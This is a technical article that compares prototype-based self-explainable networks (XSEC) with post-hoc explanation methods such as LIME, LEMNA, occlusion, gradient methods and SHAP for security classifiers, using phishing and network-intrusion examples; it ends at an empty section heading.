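# Prototype-based self-explainable neural networks for security classification, compared with post-hoc explanation methods

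## Why security classifiers need explanations, and two ways to produce them

A security classifier is a program that has learned from labelled examples to distinguish malicious files, web pages or network flows from harmless ones. Many of the accurate ones are neural networks, and nobody can tell why a network reached a verdict by reading its thousands of weights. Post-hoc explanation methods use a separate procedure to compute an explanation after the verdict, without changing the classifier. Self-explainable networks are restricted to designs in which the quantities that produce the verdict also produce the explanation. Prototype networks are self-explainable networks that compare each input with prototypes, which are learned vectors that each represent a typical pattern of one class.

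Suppose a company's classifier flags a web page that an employee opened from an e-mail. The page asks for a user name and password, its address is 118 characters long, and its form sends what the visitor enters to a different domain. An analyst in the security operations centre, the team that monitors an organisation's networks and systems for signs of compromise, has to decide how to respond. If the page is phishing, she blocks the domain, finds out who else opened the page and resets passwords. But if it is the sign-in page of a supplier that uses an outside log-in provider, blocking it stops legitimate work. A label and score alone, such as "phishing, 97%", do not help her decide whether to block the page.

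An analyst has little time to investigate each alert herself. *Cybersecurity is the True Frontier for Generative AI Success or Failure* (2026) says an analyst faces hundreds or thousands of alerts, and that explanations shorten the time to confirm an alert and help with the repair work afterwards, such as blocking the attacker's way back in. The survey *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) says analysts tend to trust a system too much or too little when it gives no reasons. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026), which reports 14 months of fieldwork in a university's operations centre, names trust in the system's reasoning as the first requirement for an AI assistant there.

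The people who build the classifier also want explanations, but for a different purpose. *SoK* (Nadeem, Vos and colleagues, 2022), a review of 75 security studies, distinguishes a model's users from its designers. Designers use explanations to check whether the model depends on a dataset artefact, a feature that separates the classes only because of how the data was collected. Of these studies, 58% support users and only 22.3% support designers.

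### The page as a list of numbers

The input to the classifier is a feature vector, the list of measured numbers that describes one page. A very short one for the page above might be

x = (118, 4, 1, 1, 2)

for the length of the URL, the number of subdomains in it, whether the page's icon comes from another domain (1 for yes), whether the form submits to another domain, and the number of input fields. There is a reason behind each choice. As *Know Your Phish* (2015) explains, attackers who disguise an address tend to produce long URLs, and phishing pages often contain several input fields because their purpose is to collect data. *Fuzzy Rough Set Feature Selection to Enhance Phishing Attack Detection* (2019) compared features across three datasets and found nine that were useful in all of them, among them URL length, subdomains and the form's destination. Real vectors are longer. *Know Your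 Phish* defines 212 features, and *PHISHREV+* (2026) still works in this way, with 87 features per URL.

A trained classifier is then a function f that turns x into a probability for each class, here 0.97 for phishing. A feature-importance explanation is a second vector of the same length as x, with one score per feature for how much that feature counted towards the prediction:

w = (0.15, 0.20, 0.05, 0.55, 0.05)

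(These numbers are invented for illustration.) The form's destination accounts for more than half of the weight, so the analyst starts by looking up who owns that domain.

### Two ways to arrive at the scores

Post-hoc methods explain a classifier after it has been trained. Some do this by changing the input and running the classifier f again. For example, if setting the fourth entry of x to 0 and leaving the others alone lowers the probability of phishing from 0.97 to 0.40, the form's destination gets a high score. Occlusion repeats this for each feature, while LIME fits a simple surrogate model to the classifier's outputs for many altered copies of the page. Both methods work on a classifier that a company has bought and cannot retrain, and neither changes its accuracy. However, explaining each alert requires many extra queries, some altered copies describe pages that could not exist, and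 the scores only estimate f's behavior from its inputs and outputs. Other post-hoc methods compute gradients, the rates at which the output changes with each feature, which requires access to the model's internals.

*A Self-Explainable Deep Architecture for Security Applications* (Shreekumar, Syu and colleagues, 2026) presents XSEC, a prototype-based network. XSEC holds several prototypes for each class, and each prototype has a mask, a vector of values near 0 or 1 that selects which features to compare. For each prototype, the network turns the selected features of the page into an embedding (another vector) and measures how close it is to the prototype. These similarity scores alone determine the class, and the importance scores come from the masks of the best-matching prototypes. If the example page closely matched a phishing prototype whose mask covers the form's destination and the number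 of subdomains, both features would receive high importance scores. The drawback is that someone has to train this network and replace the existing classifier with it.

Either way, the analyst receives the same kind of list. XSEC's prototypes are points in the embedding space with no readable form, so Shreekumar and colleagues convert the matches into feature scores instead of showing her a known phishing page that resembles the new one. The case for XSEC therefore depends on whether deriving the scores from prototype matches makes them a more accurate account of the model.

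### Where prototype networks come from

Prototype-based explanation started with image classifiers. In *Deep Learning for Case-Based Reasoning through Prototypes*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2017) built a network that classifies an input by the distance between its encoding and learned prototypes. A decoder turned each prototype back into a picture so that people could look at it. On handwritten digits, the network used 15 prototypes and reached 99.22% test accuracy, against 99.23% for an ordinary convolutional network of similar design. They objected to post-hoc methods because these can easily produce several convincing but contradictory explanations for the same decision, none of which is the real reason.

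*This Looks Like That* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2018) introduced ProtoPNet, which compares parts of an image rather than the whole, such as a bird's head with the head of a typical clay-coloured sparrow. During training, it moves each prototype onto the nearest patch from a training image of the same class. A user can then look at the patch itself, so no decoder is needed. Fauvel, Chen and Rossi (2022) adapted the design to network traffic in *A Lightweight, Efficient and Explainable-by-Design Convolutional Neural Network for Internet Traffic Classification*. Their LEXNet assigns flows to 200 applications using the size and direction of the first packets, and they report the same accuracy as the best ordinary network in their comparison.

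All of these networks use convolution, in which small filters slide along the input and detect patterns among neighbouring values. This suits pixels and packets, but the order of columns in a feature vector is arbitrary. URL length may be next to the number of subdomains, for example, but that position has no meaning for a filter to detect. XSEC addresses this with masks, which can combine any features regardless of position. The most similar methods, ProtoGate and MEDIC, were developed for biomedical tables.

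In *This looks like what?*, Elhadri, Michalski and colleagues (2025) surveyed 53 papers on networks that followed ProtoPNet and found that 42 dealt with images. They judge that these models are not yet a competitive alternative to post-hoc methods, mainly because of the quality and number of the prototypes they learn. Applying the design to security feature vectors is new, and it still has open problems even with images, where researchers know it best.

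### What a good explanation has to do

Shreekumar and colleagues set four demands that an explanation in security should meet together:

- high fidelity: it reflects the model's true prediction process
- sparsity: it marks only a small set of features as important
- stability: the same input receives a consistent explanation on every run
- low latency: it arrives quickly enough for use while an incident is going on

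The last three requirements, sparsity, stability and speed, are comparatively easy to satisfy. A routine that returned "URL length" for every alert would meet all three and still be worthless. The stability requirement covers only repeated runs of one model on one input, so any procedure without a random component meets it automatically. It does not require the explanation to stay the same after a small change to the page or a retraining of the network.

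The first demand is for what most researchers call faithfulness, which is how far an explanation reflects what the model computed. Fidelity is a convenient word for a method's score on a test of faithfulness. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, and an explanation can have either one without the other.

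If the harmless pages in the training data were mostly home pages with short addresses, the classifier might give a high phishing score to nearly any page with a long URL, including the flagged one. An explanation that ranked the form's destination first would seem plausible to an expert, because forms that send passwords to another site are common in phishing, but it would misrepresent how the classifier reached its score. The analyst would confirm the alert and trust the classifier more than it deserves. When it later flagged harmless pages with long addresses, nobody would know why. Jacovi and Goldberg suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case when a decision depends on it.

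Asking analysts whether they like an explanation therefore cannot show whether it is faithful, and neither can measuring whether they work better with it. Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate the second point with an imagined system that highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon make better decisions with it, although the highlighting has nothing to do with how the model reached its output. *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (Rajhans, 2026) reports a user study with security practitioners in which the style of an explanation alone significantly affected trust, decision accuracy and mental effort. Rajhans works for the security vendor Palo Alto Networks, but the result is unsurprising. User studies are still necessary for judging usefulness, and Nadeem and colleagues found them in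 only 14% of cases.

Chen and colleagues argue that their self-explainable network avoids this problem because it uses its explanations in the classification itself. Jacovi and Goldberg disagree with this kind of reasoning. They hold that a claim that a model is "inherently interpretable" needs the same tests as any post-hoc method, and they point to attention weights, which many researchers took for built-in explanations until later experiments cast doubt on them. The warning applies to XSEC. By construction, its class probabilities depend only on the similarity scores, but its importance scores need one more calculation. A mask records which features entered a comparison but not how much each one changed the result, so a feature could pass through the mask and make almost no difference to the embedding.

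Faithfulness is hard to test because no one has a list of the model's true reasons to compare an explanation with. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still describes validating faithfulness as an open problem, because researchers measure it through proxies that can lead to different conclusions for different tasks and models. Jacovi and Goldberg expect that no explanation will be strictly faithful, since an explanation simplifies and so loses information. They propose asking how faithful a method is for a particular model and particular inputs, which is a more practical question for someone choosing a system.

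### The five datasets behind XSEC

Shreekumar and colleagues test XSEC and its competitors on five datasets.

| Task | Features | Items | Classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDF malware | 135, describing the structure of the file | about 10,000 files | harmless, malicious |
| Phishing | 38, from the URL and the page | 10,000 pages | legitimate, phishing |
| Network intrusion | 39, from NetFlow records | 20,000 flows | benign, attack |
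| Malware families (BODMAS) | 100, selected from 2,381 | at least 15,000 programs | 5 families |
| Network attacks (NSL-KDD) | flow features | 10,000 to 20,000 flows | 4 or 5 |

In each case they train on 80% of the items and test on the remaining 20%, with the same mix of classes in both parts. They also standardise every feature by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. If URLs averaged 70 characters with a standard deviation of 32, the 118 characters of the example would become 1.5. A value of 0 then means "average" instead of "none", which matters for any method that explains a prediction by setting features to zero.

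The data are old for a field in which attackers keep changing their methods. *Phishing Dataset for Machine Learning* (Tan, 2018) contains phishing and legitimate pages collected in 2015 and 2017. It has 48 features, of which XSEC uses 38. The features were selected based on 11 research papers from 2007 to 2016, according to *Phishing Dataset*, UNIMAS's page for the collection. Phishing sites are short-lived, and *Towards Benchmark Datasets for Machine Learning Based Website Phishing Detection* (2020) warns that results from one collection may not carry over to others. NSL-KDD is a subset of a collection from 1999, and *On the Robustness of Domain Constraints* (2021), which uses it, calls it "somewhat dated". The NetFlow records (summaries of network connections) extend UNSW-NB15, which its makers designed to update NSL-KDD with more modern attacks, according to *Adversarial Examples in Constrained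 Domains* (2020).

BODMAS is the most recent of those with a known collection date. *MeLeMaD* (2025) describes the full set as 57,293 malicious and 77,142 harmless programs from August 2019 to September 2020, with timestamps that allow researchers to train on earlier malware and test on later malware. XSEC splits the data 80/20 without using the timestamps. Shreekumar and colleagues keep only the malware families with at least 3,000 samples, so the task has no harmless class, and the network only decides which family a malicious program belongs to. A "false positive" on this dataset is a program assigned to the wrong family, so the figure does not measure false alarms on harmless software.

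The number of classes in the NSL-KDD task is uncertain. The description lists five classes, which are benign traffic and the attacks neptune, satan, ipsweep and smurf. But a version of XSEC with too few prototypes scored 25% accuracy and 6.25% average precision on this task, exactly what a model would score by always giving the same answer on four classes of equal size.

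## Explaining a finished classifier by perturbing its inputs: LIME, LEMNA and occlusion

LIME, LEMNA and occlusion, three of the post-hoc methods that Shreekumar and colleagues compare with XSEC, all query the classifier with altered inputs. Their explanations can be mistaken when the altered inputs combine values that no real page or flow could have. LIME and LEMNA can also give mistaken explanations when their surrogate model fits the classifier badly.

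### LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations. A network's behaviour over all possible pages may be too complicated to write down, but close to one page a weighted sum of a few features may imitate it well. LIME looks for that weighted sum. For the flagged page x = (118, 4, 1, 1, 2), the procedure is:

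1. Make neighbours. Give each feature a switch, 1 for "keep the value" and 0 for "set it to zero", so that the page itself is (1, 1, 1, 1, 1). Choose at random how many features to keep, and which. The switches z′ = (1, 0, 1, 1, 0) produce the altered page z = (118, 0, 1, 1, 0).
2. Query the classifier. Run f on every neighbour and record the probability of phishing.
3. Weight the neighbours by closeness. Each gets the weight π(z) = exp(−D²/σ²), where D is its distance from the page and σ controls how quickly the weight falls. If D² is the number of switched-off features and σ is 2, a neighbour with one feature off has weight 0.78 and a neighbour with four off has weight 0.37.
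4. Fit a linear surrogate g to the recorded probabilities, allowing at most K features a coefficient other than zero.
5. Read the coefficients of g as the feature importance.

In step 4, LIME chooses the g that minimises

Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))² + Ω(g)

The sum adds up the squared gaps between classifier and surrogate over all neighbours, with more weight on close ones. Ω(g) penalises complexity, and Ribeiro and colleagues set it to infinity for any surrogate with more than K non-zero coefficients. Finding the best K features exactly would take too long, so they pick K features with lasso, a form of regression that pushes weak coefficients to zero, and then fit the coefficients of those K by least squares. If the form's destination gets a coefficient of 0.55, keeping its value instead of setting it to zero raises the surrogate's phishing probability by 0.55. For a classifier with several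 classes, LIME explains each class separately.

Another way to generate neighbours is to add normally distributed noise to the values instead of using switches, so a neighbour of the example page might have 3.7 subdomains. El-Mahmoud, Rivas and colleagues (2026) treat this as the standard configuration in *Protocol-Aware Auditing of Domain-Blind Feature Attribution in Network Intrusion Detection*.

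LIME is still used in intrusion detection ten years on. *L-XAIDS* (Muhammad, Yow and colleagues, 2025), for example, combines it with a second tool that ranks features over the whole dataset, to explain a classifier with 85% accuracy on UNSW-NB15.

### LEMNA

Guo, Mu and colleagues (2018) argued in *LEMNA* that two of LIME's assumptions often fail in security: that the classifier is close to linear around the input, and that features act independently. One of their test cases was a recurrent network that finds where functions begin in machine code. Such a network may react to the byte sequence 55 89 e5, which commonly opens a function, but not to any of these bytes alone. A surrogate that treats each byte separately cannot represent this dependence on the whole sequence.

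LEMNA makes its neighbours by setting random features to zero, as LIME does, but fits a different surrogate to them. In place of one linear model it uses a mixture regression, a weighted combination of m linear models:

y = a₁(β₁·x + ε₁) + … + aₘ(βₘ·x + εₘ)

Here a₁ to aₘ are the weights of the models, each β is a list with one coefficient per feature, and each ε is random noise. Several straight pieces can follow a curved decision boundary more closely than a single straight line can.

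For features that depend on their neighbours in a sequence, LEMNA adds fused lasso. This is a limit S on how much the coefficients of one linear model may change from each feature to the next:

|β₂ − β₁| + |β₃ − β₂| + … ≤ S

A small S forces adjacent features to have nearly equal coefficients, so they appear in the explanation as a group. In a product review, the surrogate would pick out "not worth the price" rather than "not" alone.

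LEMNA fits the mixture with an algorithm called expectation maximisation, because no direct formula gives the best mixture. The algorithm starts from a guess. It then assigns the neighbours to the linear models and refits each model to its own neighbours under the limit S, repeating these two steps until the models stop changing. LEMNA then takes the linear model that best approximates the classifier near x and ranks the features by that model's coefficients.

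Fused lasso only makes sense when the order of the features is meaningful. For machine code, Guo and colleagues set S to 0.0001, which keeps all coefficients of one linear model within 0.0001 of each other. For a PDF malware classifier with 135 features, they set it to 10,000, which effectively removes the limit. XSEC's feature vectors mostly have no meaningful order, so LEMNA mainly adds its mixture of linear models there.

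Where grouping does apply, it can also lead LEMNA to mark far more of the input as relevant than another method does. In *Evaluating Explanation Methods for Deep Learning in Security*, Warnecke, Arp and colleagues (2019) explained a classifier's verdict on a malicious Android app. The classifier reads the app as a long sequence of instructions. After scaling all scores to between −1 and 1, they counted the instructions that scored above 0.2. LEMNA marked 2,048, while layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the output score backwards through the network's layers, marked 14.

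Shreekumar and colleagues leave out LEMNA for the malware-family and NSL-KDD tasks, saying that it does not support more than two classes. However, Guo and colleagues describe handling several classes by fitting a separate two-class mixture for each. The gaps in the XSEC comparison therefore probably come from the implementation that Shreekumar and colleagues used.

### Occlusion

Occlusion does without a surrogate. It replaces one feature at a time with a baseline value, often zero, and takes the drop in the classifier's output as that feature's importance:

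rᵢ = f(x) − f(x with xᵢ replaced by its baseline)

Zeroing the form's destination lowered the classifier's output for the example page from 0.97 to 0.40, so the feature gets a score of 0.57. Occlusion takes d + 1 queries for a vector with d features, and it gives the same result on every run if the baseline is fixed.

Each occlusion score is exact, but it measures only what happens when one feature changes and all others stay the same. Suppose a classifier flags any page whose form or icon points to another domain. On the example page, both do. Removing either one leaves the page flagged because of the other, so both features score zero, although together they are the whole reason for the alert. LIME handles this case better because some of its neighbours have both features switched off.

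The baseline also matters, because zero represents a feature's average in XSEC's standardised data. If 30% of the pages in a dataset load their icon from another domain, zero corresponds to an original value of 0.3, which no page can have because the original feature is either 0 or 1.

### Gradient methods

Gradient methods use the network's weights to compute feature importance instead of estimating it from queries. The simplest, the saliency map, scores each feature xᵢ by the partial derivative ∂f/∂xᵢ at the input.

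A derivative can be zero for a feature that matters a great deal. If the phishing probability climbs with URL length up to 100 characters and then stays at 0.99, the derivative at 118 characters is zero. Guo and colleagues call this the zero-gradient problem. Integrated Gradients reduces it by starting from a baseline b, for example a vector of zeros, and adding up the derivatives along the straight line from b to x:

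rᵢ = (xᵢ − bᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (b + α(x − b)) dα

The variable α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input, so the integral includes the stretch where URL length was still raising the probability. The scores add up to f(x) − f(b). In practice, a finite sum approximates the integral, and Warnecke and colleagues mostly used 64 steps. DeepLIFT also compares the input with a reference, but it traces differences in activation back through the layers. Grad-CAM uses gradients at a convolutional layer to find the regions of an input that raise the score for a class, so it suits networks built for images.

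These methods usually involve no random sampling and give the same explanation on every run. Warnecke and colleagues recommend Integrated Gradients and LRP for security systems, partly because the people who want an explanation often run the classifier themselves and have its weights, which an auditor of a commercial product does not have.

For that case, they trained new networks to copy the original's predictions and explained the copies with LRP. About 7 of the 10 most important features matched those in the original's explanation for Android malware, and between 5 and 6 did for PDF files. They judge this a good alternative to perturbation methods, but an auditor would still see three or more wrong features in a list of ten.

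### When the surrogate fits poorly

A linear surrogate can be faithful only where the classifier is roughly linear. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that if the classifier is highly non-linear even close to the input, there may be no faithful linear explanation. They suggest measuring how well the surrogate matches the classifier on the neighbours and showing the user the result. This needs no extra queries, because step 2 has already collected the classifier's outputs.

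Neighbours made with switches can also be far from the original input. The nearest neighbour of the example page that differs in URL length has a length of 0 instead of 118. The classifier may behave quite differently between those two lengths, and no choice of σ brings that neighbour closer. Noise with a small spread produces nearer neighbours, but fewer of them cross the decision boundary. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) points out that sampling also adds uncertainty, since a different random set of neighbours can produce a different surrogate.

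Guo and colleagues measured how closely each surrogate matched the classifier by comparing the classifier's probability for each test input with the surrogate's estimate. For the PDF classifier, the root mean square error was 0.118 with LIME and 0.026 with LEMNA. For machine code, it was between 0.153 and 0.178 with LIME and between 0.010 and 0.020 with LEMNA. LIME's error was about 4.5 times LEMNA's on PDF files, the task closest to XSEC's data, although they describe LEMNA's error as an order of magnitude smaller on both tasks.

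This test is weak because it compares the two models only at the input, whereas the explanation consists of the surrogate's coefficients, which describe how the output changes around that input. A surrogate that returned f(x) everywhere would have zero error but explain nothing. LEMNA's surrogate is also very flexible, with six linear models and 135 features giving it up to 810 coefficients to fit to 500 neighbours. This makes a close match easier to get and weaker evidence of a good explanation. When Warnecke and colleagues removed the top-ranked features and measured how far the classifier's score fell, LIME did better than LEMNA on all four of their security systems, despite its simpler surrogate.

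A surrogate can also be useless despite a perfect fit. If the classifier gives every neighbour the same label, a flat surrogate fits them all and every coefficient is zero. Warnecke and colleagues found this to be common for harmless Android apps. Only a few features make an app look malicious, so setting features to zero often changes the label from malicious to harmless, but hardly ever the reverse. In their experience, a usable explanation requires at least 5% of the neighbours to fall into the other class, and even that is enough only in some cases. For their Android classifier Drebin+, only 31% of the harmless apps met this threshold.

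An analyst who asks why the classifier let an app through may therefore get an empty explanation from LIME, LEMNA or SHAP. Warnecke and colleagues advise against using perturbation methods in security unless another source can supply the missing information.

### When the neighbours could not exist

When LIME switches off the URL length of the example page, it gives the classifier a URL that is zero characters long and has four subdomains. The classifier returns a probability for any list of five numbers, including this one. But no training example resembled this input, so nothing in training determined what that probability should be.

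An example with two features shows the consequence. Let p be 1 if a flow uses TCP and 0 if it uses UDP, the two most common protocols for carrying data over a network. Let s be 1 if the flow contains a reset, a TCP flag that a computer sends to break off a connection, and 0 otherwise. UDP has no such flag, so an input with p = 0 and s = 1 is invalid. Classifier A computes its attack score as 0.1 + 0.8·p·s, and classifier B as 0.1 + 0.8·s.

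| Flow | p | s | Score from A | Score from B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TCP with reset | 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| TCP without reset | 1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| UDP without reset | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| UDP with reset (invalid) | 0 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

The two classifiers agree on every flow that can occur, so they have the same accuracy and raise the same alerts on real traffic.

We can use LIME to explain why A and B each flagged a TCP flow with a reset. The possible neighbours are the four rows of the table. With equal weights, the best linear surrogate for A is −0.1 + 0.4·p + 0.4·s, so the protocol and the reset look equally important. For B it is 0.1 + 0.8·s, so only the reset matters. Weighting the rows by closeness changes the size of A's coefficients but keeps them equal, as long as the weighting treats both features alike. The explanations differ only because A and B give different outputs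 for the one row that cannot exist.

The surrogate for A is off by 0.2 on every row, so its explanation also suffers from poor fit. The surrogate for B matches all four rows exactly. Checking the fit, as Ribeiro and colleagues suggest, would therefore flag only A, even though B's explanation relies on the same invalid row. Occlusion has no surrogate but also relies on that row, and it gives the protocol a score of 0.8 for A and 0 for B.

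For a developer who studies the network itself, it is reasonable that LIME treats A and B differently, because they are different functions and a faithful explanation should show how each one works. An analyst, however, wants to know what about this flow led to the alert, and A and B give the same verdict on every flow she will ever see. Because the training data contain no UDP flows with resets, chance may also determine which of the two functions a network learns. Retraining could then change the explanation without changing any verdict on real traffic.

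Gradient explanations can also depend on how a classifier behaves on invalid inputs. El-Mahmoud and colleagues compare f(u, v) = 0 and g(u, v) = v, where the rules only allow v = 0. Both functions return 0 for every valid input, but the derivative with respect to v is 0 for f and 1 for g, so a saliency map would mark v as irrelevant for f and important for g. Integrated Gradients also uses gradients at invalid inputs, such as a flow that is half TCP, along the path from a vector of zeros to x.

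Invalid neighbours also make deliberate deception possible. Warnecke and colleagues describe an attack on LIME and SHAP by Slack and colleagues, which works because the altered inputs look so unlike real data that a program can recognise them. A dishonest vendor could use one model to classify real traffic and send the altered inputs to a second model whose reasons look harmless. The explanation would then describe the second model, which never classifies real traffic.

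### The valid-query theorem

El-Mahmoud and colleagues turn the lesson of classifiers A and B into a theorem. They start from a declared list of rules and call a feature vector rule-valid if it satisfies all of them. The rules are of four kinds:

- domain rules limit single features, for example to durations that are not negative
- order rules relate features to each other, so the longest packet is at least as long as the average one
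- protocol gates set TCP-only flags to zero in every flow that is not TCP
- derived-feature rules fix a value that follows from others, such as a range that must equal maximum minus minimum

Let V be the set of rule-valid vectors and let E be an explanation method that learns about a model only by sending it queries. Take an input x in V and fix the random numbers ω that E uses. Suppose that models f and g give the same reply to every query inside V. If the run of E on f sends only queries inside V, then

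E(f, x; ω) = E(g, x; ω)

The proof goes query by query. Both runs start with the same input and random numbers, so they send the same first query. That query lies in V, so both models return the same reply. Because the replies so far are equal, the next query is also the same in both runs, and this continues until they stop and compute the same explanation.

The converse applies when the reply to a single query outside V affects the explanation. Two sets of replies that differ only at that query agree on all rule-valid inputs but produce different explanations. El-Mahmoud and colleagues add that a hypothetical set of replies need not come from any actual classifier, so the converse yields two real models with different explanations only if classifiers exist that produce both sets. In the example, A and B are those classifiers.

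"The same reply" refers to whatever information the method uses from the classifier, which is scores for LIME and derivatives for Integrated Gradients. Equal scores do not guarantee equal derivatives. For example, f(u, v) = 0 and g(u, v) = v give equal scores wherever v = 0, but their derivatives with respect to v are 0 and 1.

El-Mahmoud and colleagues also derive a bound for methods that draw random neighbours. The probability that f and g receive different explanations is at most the probability that a run contains at least one invalid query, computed for each model and taking the smaller value. This bound is useful only when invalid queries are very rare or absent. If a quarter of the possible neighbours are invalid, as in the table above, a run with 10 neighbours has a 94% chance of including one, and a run with 500 is practically certain to include one.

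The theorem rules out only one defect, an explanation that depends on how the model treats inputs that break the rules. It does not guarantee that an explanation is faithful. Even the routine that returns "URL length" for every alert satisfies the theorem, because it sends no queries.

### Repairing the queries

El-Mahmoud and colleagues change how LIME, SHAP, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT select queries, to keep those queries inside V. SHAP uses Shapley values from game theory to divide the score among the features, and fills in left-out features from a set of background examples.

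| Method | Standard configuration | Changed configuration | Do all queries obey the rules? |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | Random noise around the input | Draw a protocol, draw discrete features from training flows with that protocol, add noise to the continuous ones, then repair | Yes, for the implemented rules |
| SHAP | Background examples fill the gaps | Harmless training flows fill the gaps, then repair | Only in KernelSHAP, the version for any model |
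| Integrated Gradients | Straight line from a vector of zeros | Start from a training flow near the decision threshold, move the continuous features, then switch the discrete ones group by group | Not guaranteed |
| DeepLIFT | Vector of zeros as reference | The same kind of training flow as reference | Not guaranteed |

The repair step applies fixed rules to each query before it reaches the classifier. It brings each value into its permitted range, restores the order of minimum, mean and maximum, sets TCP-only flags to zero in non-TCP flows, and recalculates derived features. In the two-feature example, it turns the invalid UDP flow with a reset into a UDP flow without one. A and B both return 0.1 for that flow, so LIME now fits the same surrogate, 0.1 + 0.8·s, to both.

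Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT have no such repair. They can be given a better starting point and, for Integrated Gradients, a better path, but the original problem can remain. Suppose the reference is a UDP flow without a reset and the alert concerns a TCP flow with one. If the method switches the protocol first, it passes through a TCP flow without a reset, and the reset gets all the credit for both classifiers. If it switches the reset first, it passes through the invalid row of the table, a UDP flow with a reset. The protocol then gets all the credit for A, while the reset still gets it all for B. El-Mahmoud and colleagues require a fixed order but do not report which one they used.

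Even a query that passes every rule may match no real traffic. For example, a flow with two packets and 900,000 bytes is impossible, because an IP packet can hold at most 65,535 bytes. Both numbers are ordinary on their own, so the flow passes unless a rule connects the two features. The modified version of LIME can produce such combinations because it draws each discrete feature separately and adds noise to the continuous ones.

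El-Mahmoud and colleagues therefore distinguish rule-valid vectors from support-consistent vectors, which are plausible compared with a named sample of real data, and from reconstructable vectors, which some actual packet trace would produce. They do not test for support consistency or reconstructability. The invariance holds only relative to the listed rules, and a model that behaves strangely on rule-valid but impossible flows can still distort an explanation.

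Repair also makes the neighbours harder to interpret. When changing the protocol forces several flags to zero, the neighbour differs from the original flow in all of those features at once, and the surrogate has to divide a single change in score among them. El-Mahmoud and colleagues found that LIME's fidelity scores rose in some tests and fell in others. They changed the sampling and added the repair at the same time, so their results do not separate the effects of the two changes.

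Anyone who uses the repair has to write the rules first, because El-Mahmoud and colleagues describe the four kinds of rule but do not publish the exact list for each dataset. They also did not count how many queries of standard LIME or SHAP break the rules, so the size of the problem on real intrusion data is still unknown. Someone who runs LIME on their own classifier can measure this by logging every neighbour and checking it against the rules, which requires no further queries to the model.

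## Shapley values when security features depend on one another

*Why Is SHAP Not a Reliable Standalone Explanation Framework for Malware Detection?* (Mohseni, Raff and Gaur, 2026) describes SHAP as the most widely adopted feature-importance method for malware classifiers. SHAP uses the Shapley formula, which requires the classifier's output when some features are missing. There are two common methods for calculating that output, and when features depend on one another, the two methods can give different explanations of the same verdict.

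### The Shapley value

Let D be the set of all d features, and let v(S) be the classifier's output when only the features in the set S are known. The Shapley value of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! · (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every set S that does not contain i. The second bracket is the change in output when i becomes known after the features in S. The first is the share of all possible orders in which exactly those features come before i. So φᵢ is the average change that feature i makes, taken over all the orders in which the features could become known.

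Suppose pages whose form or icon points to another domain are so rare that the average output of the classifier that flags them is close to 0. On a page with both features, whichever becomes known first raises the output from about 0 to 1, and the other adds nothing. Each feature comes first in half of the orders, so each gets a Shapley value of about 0.5, whereas occlusion gave both 0.

*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) lists the properties that make the formula attractive. The scores add up to the difference between the output for x and the average output. Two features that always make the same change get the same score, and a feature that never changes v gets 0. If v is the sum of two games, each feature's score is the sum of its scores in those games. No other formula has all of these properties.

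A vector with 135 features has about 4 × 10⁴⁰ subsets, so SHAP has to approximate. KernelSHAP switches random sets of features on and off, as LIME does, and fits a weighted linear surrogate, which is why its scores can vary between runs. With all subsets included, the coefficients would be exactly the Shapley values. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, give the weight of a set with t known features as

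k(t) = (d − 1) / ( C(d, t) · t · (d − t) )

where C(d, t) is the number of sets of that size. For the five features of the example page, a neighbour with one feature missing has weight 0.2, and so does one with four missing. Those in between have 0.07. LIME's weights instead fall steadily as more features are missing.

### Two rules for missing features

A classifier cannot run on a vector with missing entries, so v(S) needs a rule for handling them. In both formulas below, E stands for an average over a sample of data.

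- Interventional SHAP keeps the known values and fills in the rest from other items, whether or not they fit together: v(S) = E[ f(known values of x, other values from a random item) ].
- Conditional SHAP fills in only values that occur together with the known ones: v(S) = E[ f(X) given that X has the known values of x ].

Classifiers A and B from the previous section, with attack scores of 0.1 + 0.8·p·s and 0.1 + 0.8·s, show the difference. Both give a TCP flow with a reset (p = s = 1) a score of 0.9. Suppose that 20% of flows are TCP with a reset, 40% are TCP without one and 40% are UDP. Both classifiers then have an average score of 0.26, which leaves 0.64 of the reset flow's score to divide between the two features.

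When only the reset is known, interventional SHAP takes the protocol from a random flow. In 40% of cases this produces the invalid UDP flow with a reset, which A scores 0.1 and B scores 0.9. Conditional SHAP takes the protocol from flows that have a reset, and all of those are TCP. The full calculation gives:

| Version | Classifier | Protocol | Reset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interventional | A | 0.16 | 0.48 |
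| Interventional | B | 0 | 0.64 |
| Conditional | A or B | 0.05 | 0.59 |

Conditional SHAP gives A and B the same explanation because it queries only valid flows, in line with the valid-query theorem. But it also gives the protocol some credit for B's verdict, which B reaches without using the protocol. Interventional SHAP avoids this but, like LIME, explains A and B differently because it also queries the invalid flow.

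A program that computes SHAP values may use either the conditional or the interventional version. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with conditional averages when they introduced it in 2017. However, *shapr* (2025), which describes a software package for conditional Shapley values, points out that their method of computing it, KernelSHAP, ignores the dependence between known and missing features. KernelSHAP is therefore interventional in practice.

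TreeSHAP, a fast version of SHAP for decision trees, originally used a third procedure. At each split, according to *Fast TreeSHAP* (2021), it follows the input's own branch if the split feature is known, and otherwise averages both branches, weighted by the share of training items in each. Its designers meant this to produce the conditional average, but *On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations* (2020) gives an example in which it does not. TreeSHAP now also has an interventional version.

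### Four lemmas about malware features

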